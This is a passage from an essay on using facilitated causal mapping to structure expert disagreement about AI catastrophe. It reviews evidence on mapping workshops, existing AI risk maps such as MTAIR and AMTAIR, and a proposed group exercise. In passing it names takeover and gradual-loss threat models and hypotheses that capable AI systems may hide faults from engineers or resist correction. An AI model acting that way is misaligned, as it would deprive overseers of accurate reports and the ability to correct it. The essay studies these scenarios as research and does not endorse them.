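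Even a silent facilitator would not make the process neutral, because the model itself affects how people think. Kapsali and colleagues observed two projects in which groups built computer simulations. When results contradicted what participants expected, the surprise led them to switch between reasoning from past cases and from the model. A cause map may have a weaker effect because it produces no results to surprise people, but the format still suits some arguments better than others. For example, a takeover is easy to draw as a chain of arrows, which has no place for the sceptic's comparison with jet engines.

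Part of the disagreement comes from using "neutral" to mean two different things. Wróbel, Lomberg and Cash separate a facilitator's impartiality from equidistance in *Facilitating design*, an exploratory classroom experiment with design teams. In mediation, impartiality usually means having no preference about the outcome, while equidistance means giving each side the same support. A facilitator who expects an AI takeover is not impartial but could still give each of the three contributors equal time and equally careful questions. A facilitator with no opinion about AI could treat them very unequally, perhaps because the sceptic is easier to understand.

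Requiring complete impartiality may also rule out facilitators who know enough about the subject. Colin Eden has argued that a facilitator needs skill in managing both a group and the content of its discussion, because the two skills multiply each other. Someone who knew nothing about AI would probably not notice that two people mean different things by "early release", and people who know enough to notice usually have a view on the dispute. It seems more realistic to ask facilitators to state their views in advance, treat the participants equally and keep a record of their choices than to look for an expert who has no opinion.

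### Safeguards

Letting participants enter ideas anonymously through workshop software addresses the fear of speaking up, but not the facilitator's influence through the opening question and the merging of concepts. Participants might also recognise prominent figures in the AI dispute by their favourite phrases.

Written scripts set out what the facilitator will ask and in what order. Tavella and Papadopoulos (2015), in *Novice facilitators and the use of scripts for managing facilitated modelling workshops*, analysed the transcript of a workshop at a food cooperative in Copenhagen. They describe how scripts helped novices acquire facilitation skills and switch between them. For a disputed subject, the greater advantage is that both sides can read the script beforehand and object to it. But any flaw they miss will recur each time the script is used. If the script begins with "How could AI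 escape control?", every session will leave out the gradual account, and the agreement between sessions will look like confirmation.

A third safeguard is to have one person lead the discussion while another draws the map. The second person can listen for conditions that the first has dropped, and has less reason to defend the first one's wording. But if the two skills multiply each other, as Eden thinks, separating them completely would be a mistake, because the person leading the discussion needs to see which links are missing to ask about them. Neither Shields nor Akkermans and Vennix compared the two arrangements, so the case for separate roles rests on reasoning, not measured results.

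Having two teams map the same material is the most informative safeguard, because it shows how much the facilitator matters in that case. Lahtinen and colleagues suggest running two independent processes in parallel for important problems. If both teams find that the dispute depends on whether early release gets faults fixed, the finding is less likely to result from one facilitator's choices. If only one team finds it, the records should show where the two maps began to differ.

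Comparing facilitators by running two workshops with the same participants is difficult because the first workshop influences what they say in the second. If the participants are split between the workshops, differences between the maps could come from the facilitators or from the participants. The comparison works better with recorded interviews or published documents, which two teams can code separately. With interviews, the interviewer's questions still affect both teams' maps, so it would be worth having two interviewers ask similar people different opening questions.

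Lahtinen's lecture describes a cheaper option than doing everything twice, which is to make one team member a devil's advocate and set checkpoints at which the team may change course. This will help only if there is money left to go back. In the three-workshop example, the team could have noticed the narrow outcome at a checkpoint after the first workshop, before a dozen links depended on it.

Facilitators from opposing camps could also work together, much as the concerned and sceptical groups did in the Forecasting Research Institute's adversarial collaboration. Each would have to accept the other's wording before it went on the map. Neither facilitator would be impartial, but the camps might be treated equally, and each would have someone in the room whom it trusts. The main weakness is that opponents can share a blind spot. A facilitator who expects a takeover and one who thinks takeover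 impossible might readily agree that the session should be about takeover, leaving no one to object on behalf of a person who fears a gradual loss.

### Language models as facilitators

Much of a facilitator's work is restating what people say, asking follow-up questions and spotting statements that might match. Language models can do all of these, and they are easiest to use when a session already runs on computers. *Demystifying facilitation* describes mapping software set up to run over the internet and uses online sessions to study what the facilitator contributes.

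A model could make some of the safeguards much easier to carry out. After a session, it could produce a second map from the same transcript under different instructions, such as to keep every condition a speaker attached to a claim. It could also interview a large group, asking half the people the question about escape and the other half the question about society. With enough people in each half, the difference between the two sets of maps would be a good estimate of the question's effect.

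But using a model doesn't remove these choices. White and Barbrook-Johnson found that small changes in their instructions altered how many causal claims GPT-4o extracted from a text, so whoever writes the instructions has part of the facilitator's influence. Two runs of one model are also not equivalent to two independent teams, because they share the tendencies the model acquired in training. Using models from different developers would help somewhat, but those models were trained on much of the same text.

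The AI dispute adds a conflict of interest, because the companies that make the most capable models are also the "developers" in the first concept on the merged map. A participant who believes that AI systems may pursue goals of their own could reasonably refuse to let an AI system phrase her objections. For this subject, it would be safer for people to facilitate and for a model to check the record afterwards, listing every statement whose wording changed between the transcript and the map. The participants could then decide which changes to accept.

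## Does mapping improve decisions?

After spending a day on a map, the members of a group may be satisfied with the session, agree with one another more, understand the problem better, or make a better decision. They can easily get one of these benefits without the others. A company's directors might enjoy a workshop, leave it united behind a plan, and then lose a lot of money on it. In the AI dispute, a pessimist and a sceptic might discover that they disagree mainly about whether capable systems would hide their faults from engineers. They would then understand each other better without agreeing more. Similarly, opponents in the Forecasting Research Institute's project found useful questions but hardly changed their estimates.

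Researchers know much more about whether people like mapping than about whether they decide better after it, because the outcomes that matter most are the hardest to measure. A questionnaire can measure satisfaction and whether people feel that they agree, though they may feel this while holding different views. Measuring understanding takes a test with right answers. The quality of a decision is harder still to measure, because an organisation sees only the results of the option it chose.

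Most of the evidence comes from group model building, often from groups that drew a causal loop diagram but built no simulation. Results from these groups should apply fairly well to other workshops where people map a problem together. They are weaker evidence about merged maps that an analyst makes from separate interviews.

### Mostly favourable case reports

Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in *Group model building effectiveness* (2002). They called the wide variety in how projects were run, reported and assessed an undesirable state of affairs. According to Dwyer and Stave's *Group Model Building Wins* (2008), most of the reports described a single project, and 88% of the cases had positive results.

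That percentage would mean more if we knew how many failures went unpublished. Suppose 50 of 100 projects succeed. If the consultants write up 44 of the successes and six of the failures, 88% of the published cases will be positive.

Much of the evidence was thin. Vennix and colleagues had collected 81 cases in an earlier version of the review, and for 67 of them the only assessment was a qualitative case study. The table gives the number of cases that reported each benefit, reported its absence, or didn't mention it.

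| Benefit | Reported | Reported as absent | Not mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insight into the problem | 67 | 4 | 10 |
| Better communication | 31 | 1 | 49 |
| Commitment to the results | 27 | 3 | 51 |
| Positive reaction from participants | 21 | 0 | 60 |

Very few cases include a reported failure of any kind, but most include no information on three of the four benefits. A consultant whose client remained uncommitted could leave commitment out of the article. Clients share the consultant's interest in calling the project a success, because they paid for it and often sponsored it inside the company.

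Only two of the 81 cases used objective measures of insight and agreement, and their results don't quite fit the method's reputation for building consensus. Insight increased significantly in both. In one, a project on health care insurance, participants' views did not become significantly more alike. In the other, a field experiment with a control group, people came to agree more about goals but not significantly more about strategies for reaching them. Two cases are too few to settle much, but they suggest that mapping may help people understand a problem without helping them agree on what to do about it.

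Even a well-measured gain in understanding needs to be compared with what people learn in other ways. Vennix and colleagues mention a 1990 experiment in which people learned about a system from a computer simulation, but a control group learned about as much by traditional means. Studies that test only workshop participants would miss this.

In the 81 cases, the closest measure of decision quality is what the organisations did afterwards. Of 64 projects on real problems, 33 led to changes in the organisation, and 19 of those had reported good results from the changes. This is a respectable record for a form of consulting. But acting on a model's conclusions shows only that the client believed them, and no one knows what the same managers would have achieved after an ordinary meeting.

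Researchers have since published more quantitative studies. Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2015), in *Recent Evidence On The Effectiveness Of Group Model Building*, counted at least 45. They recommend that researchers study several cases at a time, work more in applied settings than in controlled ones, and add objective measures to their surveys. The last recommendation implies that much of the evidence, even in the quantitative studies, was still participants' opinions.

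### Twenty-six groups and a failing magazine

Researchers can score decisions directly in a controlled experiment if they have a model of the problem. *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* (McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues, 2009) reports an experiment with 26 groups of five business students at Radboud University in the Netherlands. Each group played the managers of the *Saturday Evening Post*, an American magazine with falling profits, and had one hour to decide what to do.

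Thirteen groups drew a causal loop diagram with a facilitator, who had a whiteboard and explained the method in the first few minutes. The other 13 met without support. In each, one student chaired while also taking part in the discussion, and the group had only pen and paper.

The case should have given mapping a good chance to help. Each student had a different post, such as circulation or production, and information the others lacked. The magazine's problem involved one major feedback loop, and the right remedy was counterintuitive. Groups that pooled their information and found the loop ought to have made better decisions than groups that followed their first instincts.

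The researchers scored the decisions with a simulation of the magazine that another researcher had built from its history. They raised or lowered by 20% each policy a group had chosen to change, then recorded the financial result. The mapping groups averaged −523 and the unsupported groups −527, a negligible difference given that scores within each condition typically varied by about 200. The mapping groups also weren't more satisfied with their meetings and didn't rate their reasoning, creativity or use of evidence more highly.

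The mapping groups gave lower ratings than the others, averaging 18.1 against 20.5, on a scale that covered participation, common understanding and team spirit. The researchers had tested only whether mapping raised the ratings, so their analysis could not detect a drop. An ordinary two-sided test would have found the difference significant, though it would somewhat overstate the certainty because it treats five people in the same meeting as five independent observations. Still, people often recommend mapping for building consensus, and in this study it did no better than an unaided meeting at giving participants a sense of consensus.

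The facilitators' limited experience may explain part of this. The researchers needed five facilitators to cover all the sessions, and classed three as having low experience and two as having medium. The rating scales are arbitrary, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

| Average score | No facilitator | Low experience | Medium experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participation and common understanding | 20.5 | 15.8 | 19.5 |
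| Overall satisfaction | 20.9 | 18.4 | 22.1 |
| Simulated financial result | −527 | −518 | −527 |

Groups with more experienced facilitators gave significantly higher ratings than groups with less experienced ones. But on average they felt no more united than groups with no facilitator, and their decisions were no better than those of other groups. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and with only five facilitators, the difference in ratings could easily be due to personality rather than experience. They also found several gender effects they hadn't planned to look for, such as higher ratings in single-sex groups. With that many comparisons, a few will be significant by chance.

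The experiment found no sign that mapping improved decisions, but it was too small to rule out a large benefit. With thirteen groups in each condition, a rough 95% confidence interval for the effect runs from about 160 points worse to 165 points better. An improvement of 165 points would move an average group to about the 80th percentile of the unsupported groups.

McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues suggest several reasons why mapping might not have helped. The mapping groups had to learn a new method and build a diagram within the hour, which left little time to consider solutions, while the unsupported groups could discuss solutions from the start. The problem may also have been too simple for a diagram to make a difference, or too hard to solve even with one.

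They also suggest that a group can discover the right causal structure and still choose the wrong policy, because a diagram with plus and minus signs doesn't show how large or how quick each effect is. Likewise, someone who understood every arrow on the merged AI map still wouldn't know whether a government should delay releases.

### Drawing a diagram or being given one

Mapping workshops combine a facilitator, a structured discussion and a diagram, so researchers can't tell from a difference between groups which of these caused it. In *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018) tried to isolate the diagram. They used the *Saturday Evening Post* case again, but each participant worked alone and only imagined being part of a group. The conference version, *Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*,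 reports 93 participants, all third-year business students.

The experiment had four conditions. In the first, participants received notes from a meeting but no diagram. In the second, they used their information to build a causal loop diagram themselves. In the third, they received a finished diagram, and in the fourth, they received that diagram and all the information that had been divided among the managers.

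The researchers compared participants' decisions and their understanding of the problem's structure. The main finding was that using a diagram had no effect on how well people understood the structure, how confident they were in their decisions, or how much importance they gave to the critical information. Presumably the diagrams did not clearly improve decisions either, since that would have been the main finding.

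Among people who built their own diagram, those who understood the structure better also tended to be more confident and to give the critical information more weight. This could be a modest advantage, because it gives a group some reason to listen to its more confident members. But building a diagram didn't improve understanding on average, and the correlation doesn't show that it improved anyone's.

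This experiment is a useful check on the earlier one because participants worked alone, so a poor facilitator or an awkward group cannot explain its result. But working alone also meant that they had nobody to tell them when an arrow was missing or pointed the wrong way, as people in a workshop do. The two experiments also share a university and a business case, the *Saturday Evening Post*, so any peculiarity of that case would affect both.

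### Comparisons on real problems

Of the comparisons here, Dwyer and Stave's reached the most favourable conclusion. They studied two groups that advised local governments on the growth of Las Vegas from 2004. One was a task force of 17 citizens, with two professional facilitators who used conventional methods. The other was a group of 12 to 15 staff from local government bodies, which Dwyer and Stave facilitated themselves using group model building.

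Dwyer and Stave sorted 2,769 comments from the two sets of meetings by subject. In the conventional group, about 30% of the discussion was about the problem, over 40% about solutions and less than 5% about causes. One member recalled, "We kept mixing the problem and potential solutions in the same pot". The group that built a model moved from the problem to its causes and then to solutions. Dwyer and Stave also rated this group higher on every measure of how it worked and what it achieved, including communication, consensus and commitment.

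The difference in what the two groups talked about is believable, partly because people asked to draw causes are almost certain to talk about causes. Dwyer and Stave didn't assess the quality of either group's recommendations, so we can't tell from their study whether this difference led to better advice.

The modelling group's higher ratings have many possible explanations. Government staff may find it easier to agree than citizens chosen to represent opposing interests. The modelling group also met 42 times, twice as often as the task force. Dwyer and Stave were rating their own work, and although they followed a detailed protocol, the protocol may have favoured the group they knew better. It had them give a score in the middle of the scale when they had observed no behaviour either way. They attended nearly all of the modelling group's meetings but observed only about half of the task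 force's, so missing observations would tend to pull the task force's scores towards the middle, even where they should have been high.

Herrera, McCardle-Keurentjes and Videira (2016), in *Evaluating Facilitated Modelling Processes and Outcomes*, made a fairer comparison by splitting real management teams. Eighteen managers took part, from a small hospitality firm and a public waste-management organisation in Portugal. In each organisation, two groups matched for age, sex and profession worked on the same problem. The hospitality groups worked on how to raise profits by 2020, and the waste-management groups on how to meet a recycling target by the same year.

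In each organisation, one group drew a causal loop diagram in its first workshop and the other made a cognitive map in the style of Eden and Ackermann's SODA. In a second workshop, every group tested its ideas on a computer simulation that the facilitator had built from the first workshop's results. All four groups used some kind of map, so the study can compare the two methods but can't show whether either works better than an ordinary meeting.

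The managers named their three best solutions before and after the workshops. Seven of the nine who used SODA replaced all three, compared with two of the eight causal loop participants who answered. Herrera and colleagues reasonably call this cognitive change, but a change of mind isn't necessarily an improvement. A manager who began with the right answer and kept it would show no cognitive change by this measure.

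Which method produced more agreement depended on how agreement was measured. Managers who used causal loop diagrams felt that their group had reached more consensus, and reported more commitment to its solution, than those who used SODA. But when the researchers sorted the solutions that individuals proposed at the end, the SODA groups' proposals were more alike. For an AI mapping exercise, this is a good reason to ask people separately what they believe before reporting that they agree.

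The SODA groups may have been less committed to the model because the managers couldn't recognise their own maps in it. They drew one kind of diagram in the first workshop and saw another kind in the second, and some complained that the simulation left out details they had raised.

In both organisations, the two groups favoured different solutions. The SODA groups looked more outside the organisation, for example to expansion or working with stakeholders, while the other groups concentrated on causes that managers could control. This suggests that the mapping method can affect a decision, but nobody assessed which solutions were better. Each group had four or five people, so the difference could also be due to who was in it. Herrera and colleagues used no statistical tests because the sample was small.

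### Mapping before choosing

The strongest claim that mapping improves decisions comes from research on individuals and concerns framing bias, the tendency to choose differently between the same options when their wording changes. Suppose a company has 600 jobs at risk. One plan will certainly save 200. Another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saves none, so both save 200 on average. People tend to prefer the certain plan when they hear how many jobs each would save, and the gamble when they hear how many each would lose.

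*Breaking the frame* (Hodgkinson, Bown and colleagues, 1999) tested whether causal mapping protects people from framing bias. Final-year management students read about a strategic decision worded either positively or negatively. Half of them mapped the problem before choosing, and the rest chose first and mapped afterwards. The wording influenced the students who chose first but not those who mapped first. The researchers repeated the experiment with senior managers, using a scenario close to a dilemma their own organisation faced, and got the same result.

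This is better evidence than a satisfaction survey because it concerns what people chose rather than how they felt about choosing. The study also had a control group that drew maps, so the benefit can't come merely from taking part in a mapping study. But people who map first also think longer about the problem before they commit, and the extra thought alone might remove the bias.

Wright and Goodwin (2002) raised this objection in *Eliminating a framing bias by using simple instructions to 'think harder'*, reporting that a simpler procedure, encouraging students to think harder, removed the bias without a causal map. They also found no framing bias among people with managerial experience, so they doubted that it matters much in real strategic decisions. Experienced people avoided risks or invented new strategies, which the original tasks did not capture.

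Hodgkinson, Maule and colleagues replied in the same journal with *Further reflections on the elimination of framing bias in strategic decision making* (2002). They reanalysed their critics' data and reached the opposite conclusion. They argued that the alternative procedure was really a decision tree approach, in which people lay out their options and the possible results of each, and that it was far from simple. In their analysis, it failed to remove the bias and left people confused. They also said the critics' data supported the realism of the original experiments.

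The two sides disagree even about what the alternative procedure was, so we can't use its results to judge how well thinking without a map works. A fairer test would have some people map before choosing, others spend the same time writing about the problem without a map, and a third group choose at once. If writing worked as well as mapping, an organisation could get the same benefit without mapping. The original experiments don't rule this out, so they are good evidence that mapping first is better than choosing first, but weak evidence that the map itself is responsible.

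Removing a framing bias is also only a small part of making a good decision. It makes people's choices more consistent, but not necessarily correct. The participants in these studies worked on their own maps, and a group that merges its maps faces problems that an individual doesn't. The result is still relevant to AI policy, where one adviser may speak of a 10% chance of catastrophe and another of a 90% chance of avoiding it. Officials who map the problem before hearing a recommendation might be less swayed by the wording.

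### Whether a laboratory can test these methods

Practitioners can respond to the disappointing experiments by noting that they designed these methods for people who have argued about a problem for months, know it well and will have to live with the decision. A student who plays a circulation manager for an hour has no career at stake and no history of conflict with the production department. Herrera and colleagues make a version of this argument, warning that researchers who seek control can make an experiment so artificial that its results don't apply to real life, and that results depend heavily on how much participants care about the issue.

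Much of this is right, particularly the point about time. A single SODA interview can take as long as the whole student meeting did. An experiment that gives a group one hour to learn a method, draw a diagram and reach a decision mainly tests whether mapping is worthwhile for people in a hurry. It provides little evidence about a project that lasts several months.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of the methods' general claims. Supporters say that drawing a diagram together helps people share information and see how causes connect. Students also have private information and limited understanding, so if the methods help as much as supporters believe, students should benefit at least a little in a simple task. In the 2018 experiment, even people who received a finished diagram and all the information showed no gain in understanding from the diagram.

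The argument also applies to results that favor mapping. Wright and Goodwin used much the same objection, that the tasks were unlike real strategic decisions, to dismiss an experiment in which mapping did well. Supporters who reject unfavorable results because student tasks are too artificial therefore can't cite the student half of the framing research as evidence for mapping.

Real projects have the opposite weakness. A group that has spent three days with an outside expert may do better simply because somebody took its problem seriously, which researchers call the Hawthorne effect. The claim that mapping works best on political problems also has little support. The politically sensitive project that failed in Akkermans and Vennix's study is also one of Vennix and colleagues' 81 cases, and it accounts for a surprisingly large share of the few failures reported there. One failed project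 doesn't prove that mapping fails on political problems, but supporters can't assume that mapping would have done better in a harder setting than it did in the student experiments.

The Portuguese study shows that some organisations will let researchers split their managers into separate groups, which suggests that a controlled comparison is possible. Researchers could recruit many organisations and, in each, randomly assign one group to mapping and another to an equally long meeting with an equally skilled facilitator who doesn't use maps. Outsiders who don't know which method each group used could then judge the plans. The groups could also predict what would happen over the following year, and the researchers could score those predictions.

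Such a trial would have to be large. To have an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of half a standard deviation, researchers comparing independent groups would need about 64 groups in each condition. With five people per group, that means 640 participants, nearly five times as many as in the 2009 experiment. Pairing groups from the same organisation would reduce the number somewhat, but the study would still be expensive.

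Even a trial of this size could measure only part of what people want to know about AI risk. Researchers could test whether mapping helps people predict next year's AI developments or explain an opponent's argument in terms the opponent accepts. They couldn't score decisions about catastrophe against a simulation, as was done with the model of the magazine, because nobody has a trustworthy simulation of an AI takeover.

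## Maps of AI risk so far and what a group exercise would require

Researchers have been diagramming the arguments about AI catastrophe since at least 2019. Analysts drew most of these diagrams from published work and then asked experts to comment, so the diagrams show how a few people read the debate. People on opposing sides of the debate did not draw their own maps that could then be merged.

### Cottier and Shah's diagram

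Cottier and Shah (2019), in *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment*, put the main disputed claims about alignment into one diagram. Alignment here means getting an AI system to reliably do what its overseer intends. Many of the boxes hold questions, such as whether the first AI system to match people at nearly all economically useful mental work will behave like a single agent pursuing goals, or whether AI capabilities will jump suddenly. The answers lead to further questions, disaster scenarios, or the kinds of research that someone with that answer might favour.

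A box labelled "Creeping failure" contains an early version of the gradual account, in which AI gains influence in small steps and the economic incentives outweigh the problems at each step. The arrows show how evidence for one idea bears on another, so the diagram is closer to an argument map than a cause map.

Readers' comments on the diagram show how quickly the reasons behind a link can be lost. One reader asked why an arrow ran from goal-directed AI to people being economically outcompeted. A reply a few months after publication said that nobody had written down the reason in detail, so the reason was no longer certain. The same reply rejected another possible arrow as too weak for the diagram's "clutter budget". Readers could not tell from the diagram that some arrows were missing only for lack of room.

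Other readers pointed out that the diagram left out deliberate misuse of AI and the question of whether AI researchers will be careful by default. Cottier and Shah had limited the scope on purpose, partly out of personal interest. In October 2021, a reader who had begun rebuilding the diagram in other software asked whether anybody still used it.

### MTAIR and its missing loops

By then, the Modeling Transformative AI Risks project (MTAIR) was expanding the diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), says the team relied on an extensive literature review and on discussions with experts. The model has six main parts.

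| Part of the model | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Analogies and general assumptions | What precedents such as human evolution suggest about machine intelligence |
| Paths to advanced AI | Which technologies could produce it, and when |
| Growth in capabilities | Whether AI will improve itself, and whether progress will come in jumps |
| Learned optimisation | Whether training could produce a system with goals of its own |
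| Safety research | Whether current research programmes would make AI safer |
| Failure modes | How a catastrophe would come about |

The last part of the model separates two kinds of disaster. In one, an AI system or a coalition gains enough power to overcome everyone else. In the other, no one gains that much power, but people lose control to many systems at once. The second can happen without misaligned AI, if competition between people using AI destroys most of what they value. The model can therefore represent both the takeover and the gradual-loss positions.

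It also contained a question close to the small merged map's best candidate for a crux, which was whether early release gets faults fixed. The module "Correct course as we go" covers whether people could repair a misbehaving system after building it. The answer depends on whether the system accepts correction, whether it hides its faults and how fast AI is improving. A sceptic and a person who fears a takeover could each have marked their beliefs on this module.

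An arrow in MTAIR means that information about one item changes the probability of another. The team stated that the model is "not a causal model per se", although some of its arrows represent causes. This matters to anyone choosing a policy because some items, such as human evolution, may help predict how fast AI will improve but are not things a government can act on.

The model also does not allow loops. One of its inputs is a race to build advanced AI, which can bring advanced AI closer, but no arrow can lead back to show that each advance intensifies the race. A person who believes in that feedback can't record it. Making a separate copy of each concept for each year would have solved this, but the map becomes unwieldy, since 20 concepts over five years become 100.

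The team planned to collect experts' probabilities, using either selected experts' estimates or a weighted average, and then run the model many times with randomly drawn values. It first had to find out whether the experts meant the same things by the same words. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* describes a card-sorting task for this purpose. A participant groups cards labeled with AI safety terms, explains the groups aloud and adds any missing terms. The interviewer asks how the groups relate and whether other people would agree with the grouping.

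The team had tried the task internally but not yet with outside experts, and it hadn't worked out how to summarise the results except by describing the conversations at length. Englander, one of the project's leads, wrote in a comment that the team had done little of the quantitative part and had not reached the formal elicitation. The 2022 report describes initial software that can take probability estimates.

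In the meantime, the project's series of posts, *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, treated readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation. Comments can catch mistakes, but the posts appeared on forums devoted largely to AI safety, so people who think the subject is overblown were unlikely to read them or correct the model's account of their views.

### Automating the work

For the thesis *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) built AMTAIR, a system that uses language models to do MTAIR's kind of work. The thesis chapter *Context and Theoretical Foundations* estimates that MTAIR's approach took 200 to 400 expert-hours per argument. Each MTAIR model also represented only one worldview, and updating it meant rebuilding most of it.

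In AMTAIR, a language model first turns a text into an outline that lists each claim's causes beneath it, then adds probabilities to make the outline a Bayesian network. The network's arrows are meant to be causal, unlike many of MTAIR's, but a Bayesian network can't contain loops either.

The main difficulty, which human coders also face, is that careful readers can draw the same passage differently. *The Validation Frontier*, an appendix to the thesis, describes a passage that one expert draws as a single chain and another as three separate causes. It treats both drawings as reasonable. The passage's author could often say which is correct, though, so the appendix is too quick to argue that asking misunderstands the task.

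Two people who independently extracted arguments from the same texts agreed on about 85% of the main causal links and 70% of the concepts, but the correlation between their probabilities was only about 0.6. AMTAIR scored 0.75 to 0.80 out of 1 on structure for well-organised arguments, and did about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers. Its probabilities fell within 0.15 of experts' estimates in 70% of cases.

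Errors of this size compound along a chain. Recording 75% instead of 90% for each of five steps cuts the combined probability from 59% to 24%. The errors won't usually all run in the same direction, but a reader who sees only the combined probability can't tell whether they did. Meyer calls the validation preliminary.

An error in the thesis shows why people should check maps of their own arguments. *Context and Theoretical Foundations* lists six probabilities for an argument by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher who has written about power-seeking AI: 0.80, 0.95, 0.40, 0.65, 0.50 and 0.65. It gives the overall probability as about 5%, but these numbers multiply to 6.4%. Either one of the steps or the overall figure is wrong, and Carlsmith could probably say which quickly.

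### Flowcharts and a simulation with loops

*Context and Theoretical Foundations* is about turning one author's argument into a model. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* has a flowchart for each of six dangers: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, sudden loss of control, gradual loss of control, environmental damage and geopolitical conflict. Its single author worked from the literature, chose one example scenario for each danger and assigned no probabilities. The flowchart for sudden loss of control follows a work of fiction in which a superintelligent AI makes bioweapons and builds drones.

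The paper's flowchart for gradual loss of control leaves out the feedback loops, but its advice on where to intervene is more useful. Most safeguards against a sudden loss of control have to come early, by halting development before systems become too capable. Safeguards against a gradual loss mostly have to come later, because people want generally capable AI and the danger comes from how society absorbs it.

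At about the time of Cottier and Shah's diagram, *Alternative Techniques for Mapping Paths to HLAI* (2019) proposed adapting fuzzy cognitive maps, which allow loops, to the technical routes to human-level AI. Methods for merging such maps have improved since. *Combining Relevant Expert Knowledge Using Mixtures of Feedback Fuzzy Cognitive Maps* (2026) combines several experts' maps without removing their feedback loops, and measures an expert's relevance by how far that expert's answer differs from the combined one. A lone sceptic might score highly on this measure, whereas simple averaging would obscure the sceptic's view.

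In 2026 a project team built a simulation of AI governance centred on feedback loops. *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI* describes how the team wrote plain-English stories about the loops, checked them against research and turned them into a model. In one loop, AI progress speeds up further progress. In another, harm caused by AI angers the public, which leads to regulation that slows progress.

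A smaller model by the same team asks when a limit such as regulation can stop growth that feeds on itself. Write C for AI capability, L for the limit and C − L for the gap between them. The following equations reproduce the behaviour the team reports:

growth of C = a(C − L), and growth of L = b(C − L).

Subtracting one from the other shows that the gap grows at a rate of (a − b)(C − L). If b is larger than a, the gap closes and capability levels off. If the two are equal, the gap stays the same and capability grows at a constant rate. If b is smaller, capability grows exponentially. The starting level of capability affects the timing and the final level, but not which of these happens. In this simple model, someone who expects institutions to cope and someone who expects them to fail may disagree only about whether b is larger than a.

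The team revised the model's logic when its outcomes seemed implausible. This is a sensible way for a team to examine its own beliefs, but a sceptic would have found different outcomes implausible and revised different links.

### Nobody has yet mapped the dispute as a group

No published exercise from 2025 or 2026 appears to have brought together people with opposing views on AI catastrophe to map it with a facilitator. The closest exercises either addressed a different subject or did not include mapping.

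*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) reports three-hour participatory mapping workshops with two groups. This is a form of group mapping, but its subject was a public register of government algorithms rather than catastrophe scenarios. The researchers had drafted a map from documents for participants to annotate, which saves time but means everyone starts from the researchers' map.

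Other exercises asked people to list or rank risks. *Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks to Support Ideation* (2026) recruited 45 AI practitioners in three locations to identify the risks of chatbot companions. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts judged how severe the harm from each of 24 kinds of risk might be over five years. The ratings don't show how each expert expects the harm to come about.

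Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) drew on a workshop of 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, but the subject was how to model AI risk, not what each participant believed. They observe that work on catastrophic AI risk usually leaves disagreement implicit, in narratives or in a choice of several scenarios. They also note that a European code of practice tells developers to use "state of the art" risk modelling without defining the term. Group mapping could partly fill that gap by showing regulators which links in a model the experts dispute.

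*Solving the Right Problem*, a project by Existential Risk Observatory, MIT FutureTech and Future of Life Institute, has the most similar aim. It is meant to move researchers towards consensus on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Its first stage is a systematic review of published threat models, and experts can suggest documents that the search missed. The review could supply a good list of concepts for a later mapping exercise, but if that exercise aimed for consensus, its map would tend to leave out the disputed links.

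The table compares the main maps with an exercise in the style of Eden and Ackermann's SODA.

| Map | Who supplied the beliefs | Can it contain loops? | Who checked it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier and Shah's diagram | Published arguments, as the authors read them | Not designed for causal loops | Colleagues and online readers |
| MTAIR | Literature, team members and expert feedback | No | Outside researchers and online readers |
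| AMTAIR | One text at a time | No | Two human extractors, for some texts |
| Six pathway flowcharts | Literature, as one author read it | None drawn | No check by the people whose scenarios it uses |
| Simulation of AI governance | Project team and literature | Yes | The team's own sense of what is plausible |
| SODA exercise | Participants, through interviews | Yes | The participants |

### A group exercise about one decision

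A mapping exercise needs to focus on a decision, because otherwise nobody can tell which of a thousand statements matter. Participants could consider whether a government should require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger AI model helps to build the next one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed this wait in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), among other measures for a law on the leading AI developers.

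Twelve people would take part, three from each of four groups: those who fear a takeover, those who fear a gradual loss of influence, those who expect institutions to set the pace, and those who think catastrophic risks are overstated. Each group would nominate strong opponents from the other groups, so that no organiser could fill a position with its weakest advocates. Officials who might draft the law would attend as the client but would add no beliefs to the map.

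Each of the four groups writes one opening question, and every participant answers all four questions in a 90-minute interview. The interviewer asks what would make each step happen, what would stop it and roughly when it would occur. The question about timing matters because forecasts made up about a quarter of the root disagreements that Koçak and colleagues found. Participants also sort a few cards with terms such as "much stronger model" and "loss of control", as in the task the MTAIR team designed.

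Two facilitation teams each map every participant's views, working from the same interview recordings without seeing each other's maps. The teams divide the interviews so that each team's interviewer meets people from all four groups. Every participant then corrects both versions of their own map. If both teams misread the sceptics in the same way, the interview questions are probably at fault, but if only one team misreads them, the problem is probably in its coding.

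Each team merges its 12 maps and keeps a record of every change in wording. It then redraws each person's part of the merged map in the merged vocabulary, without names. Each participant tries to pick out their own map from a set of three, which also includes the maps of the two others who share their position. If everyone guessed, eight or more of the 12 would succeed only about 2% of the time.

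Participants can pick the right map even if it caricatures their views, so they also mark anything on it that they would refuse to defend in public. The three people in each group then judge whether their group's combined map represents their position fairly. If two of the three say no, the team goes back to the interviews before doing anything else.

**Marking who accepts each link.** The teams compare their merged maps, settle what differences they can with the participants, and keep about 60 links that lie on paths from the wait to a good or bad outcome. Everybody then marks each link as accepted, rejected, true only under a stated condition, or never considered. At 20 seconds a link, this takes 20 minutes. The marks for a few links might look like this, with invented answers.

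| Link | Fears takeover | Fears gradual loss | Stresses institutions | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait → more testing before the model helps build the next | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts |
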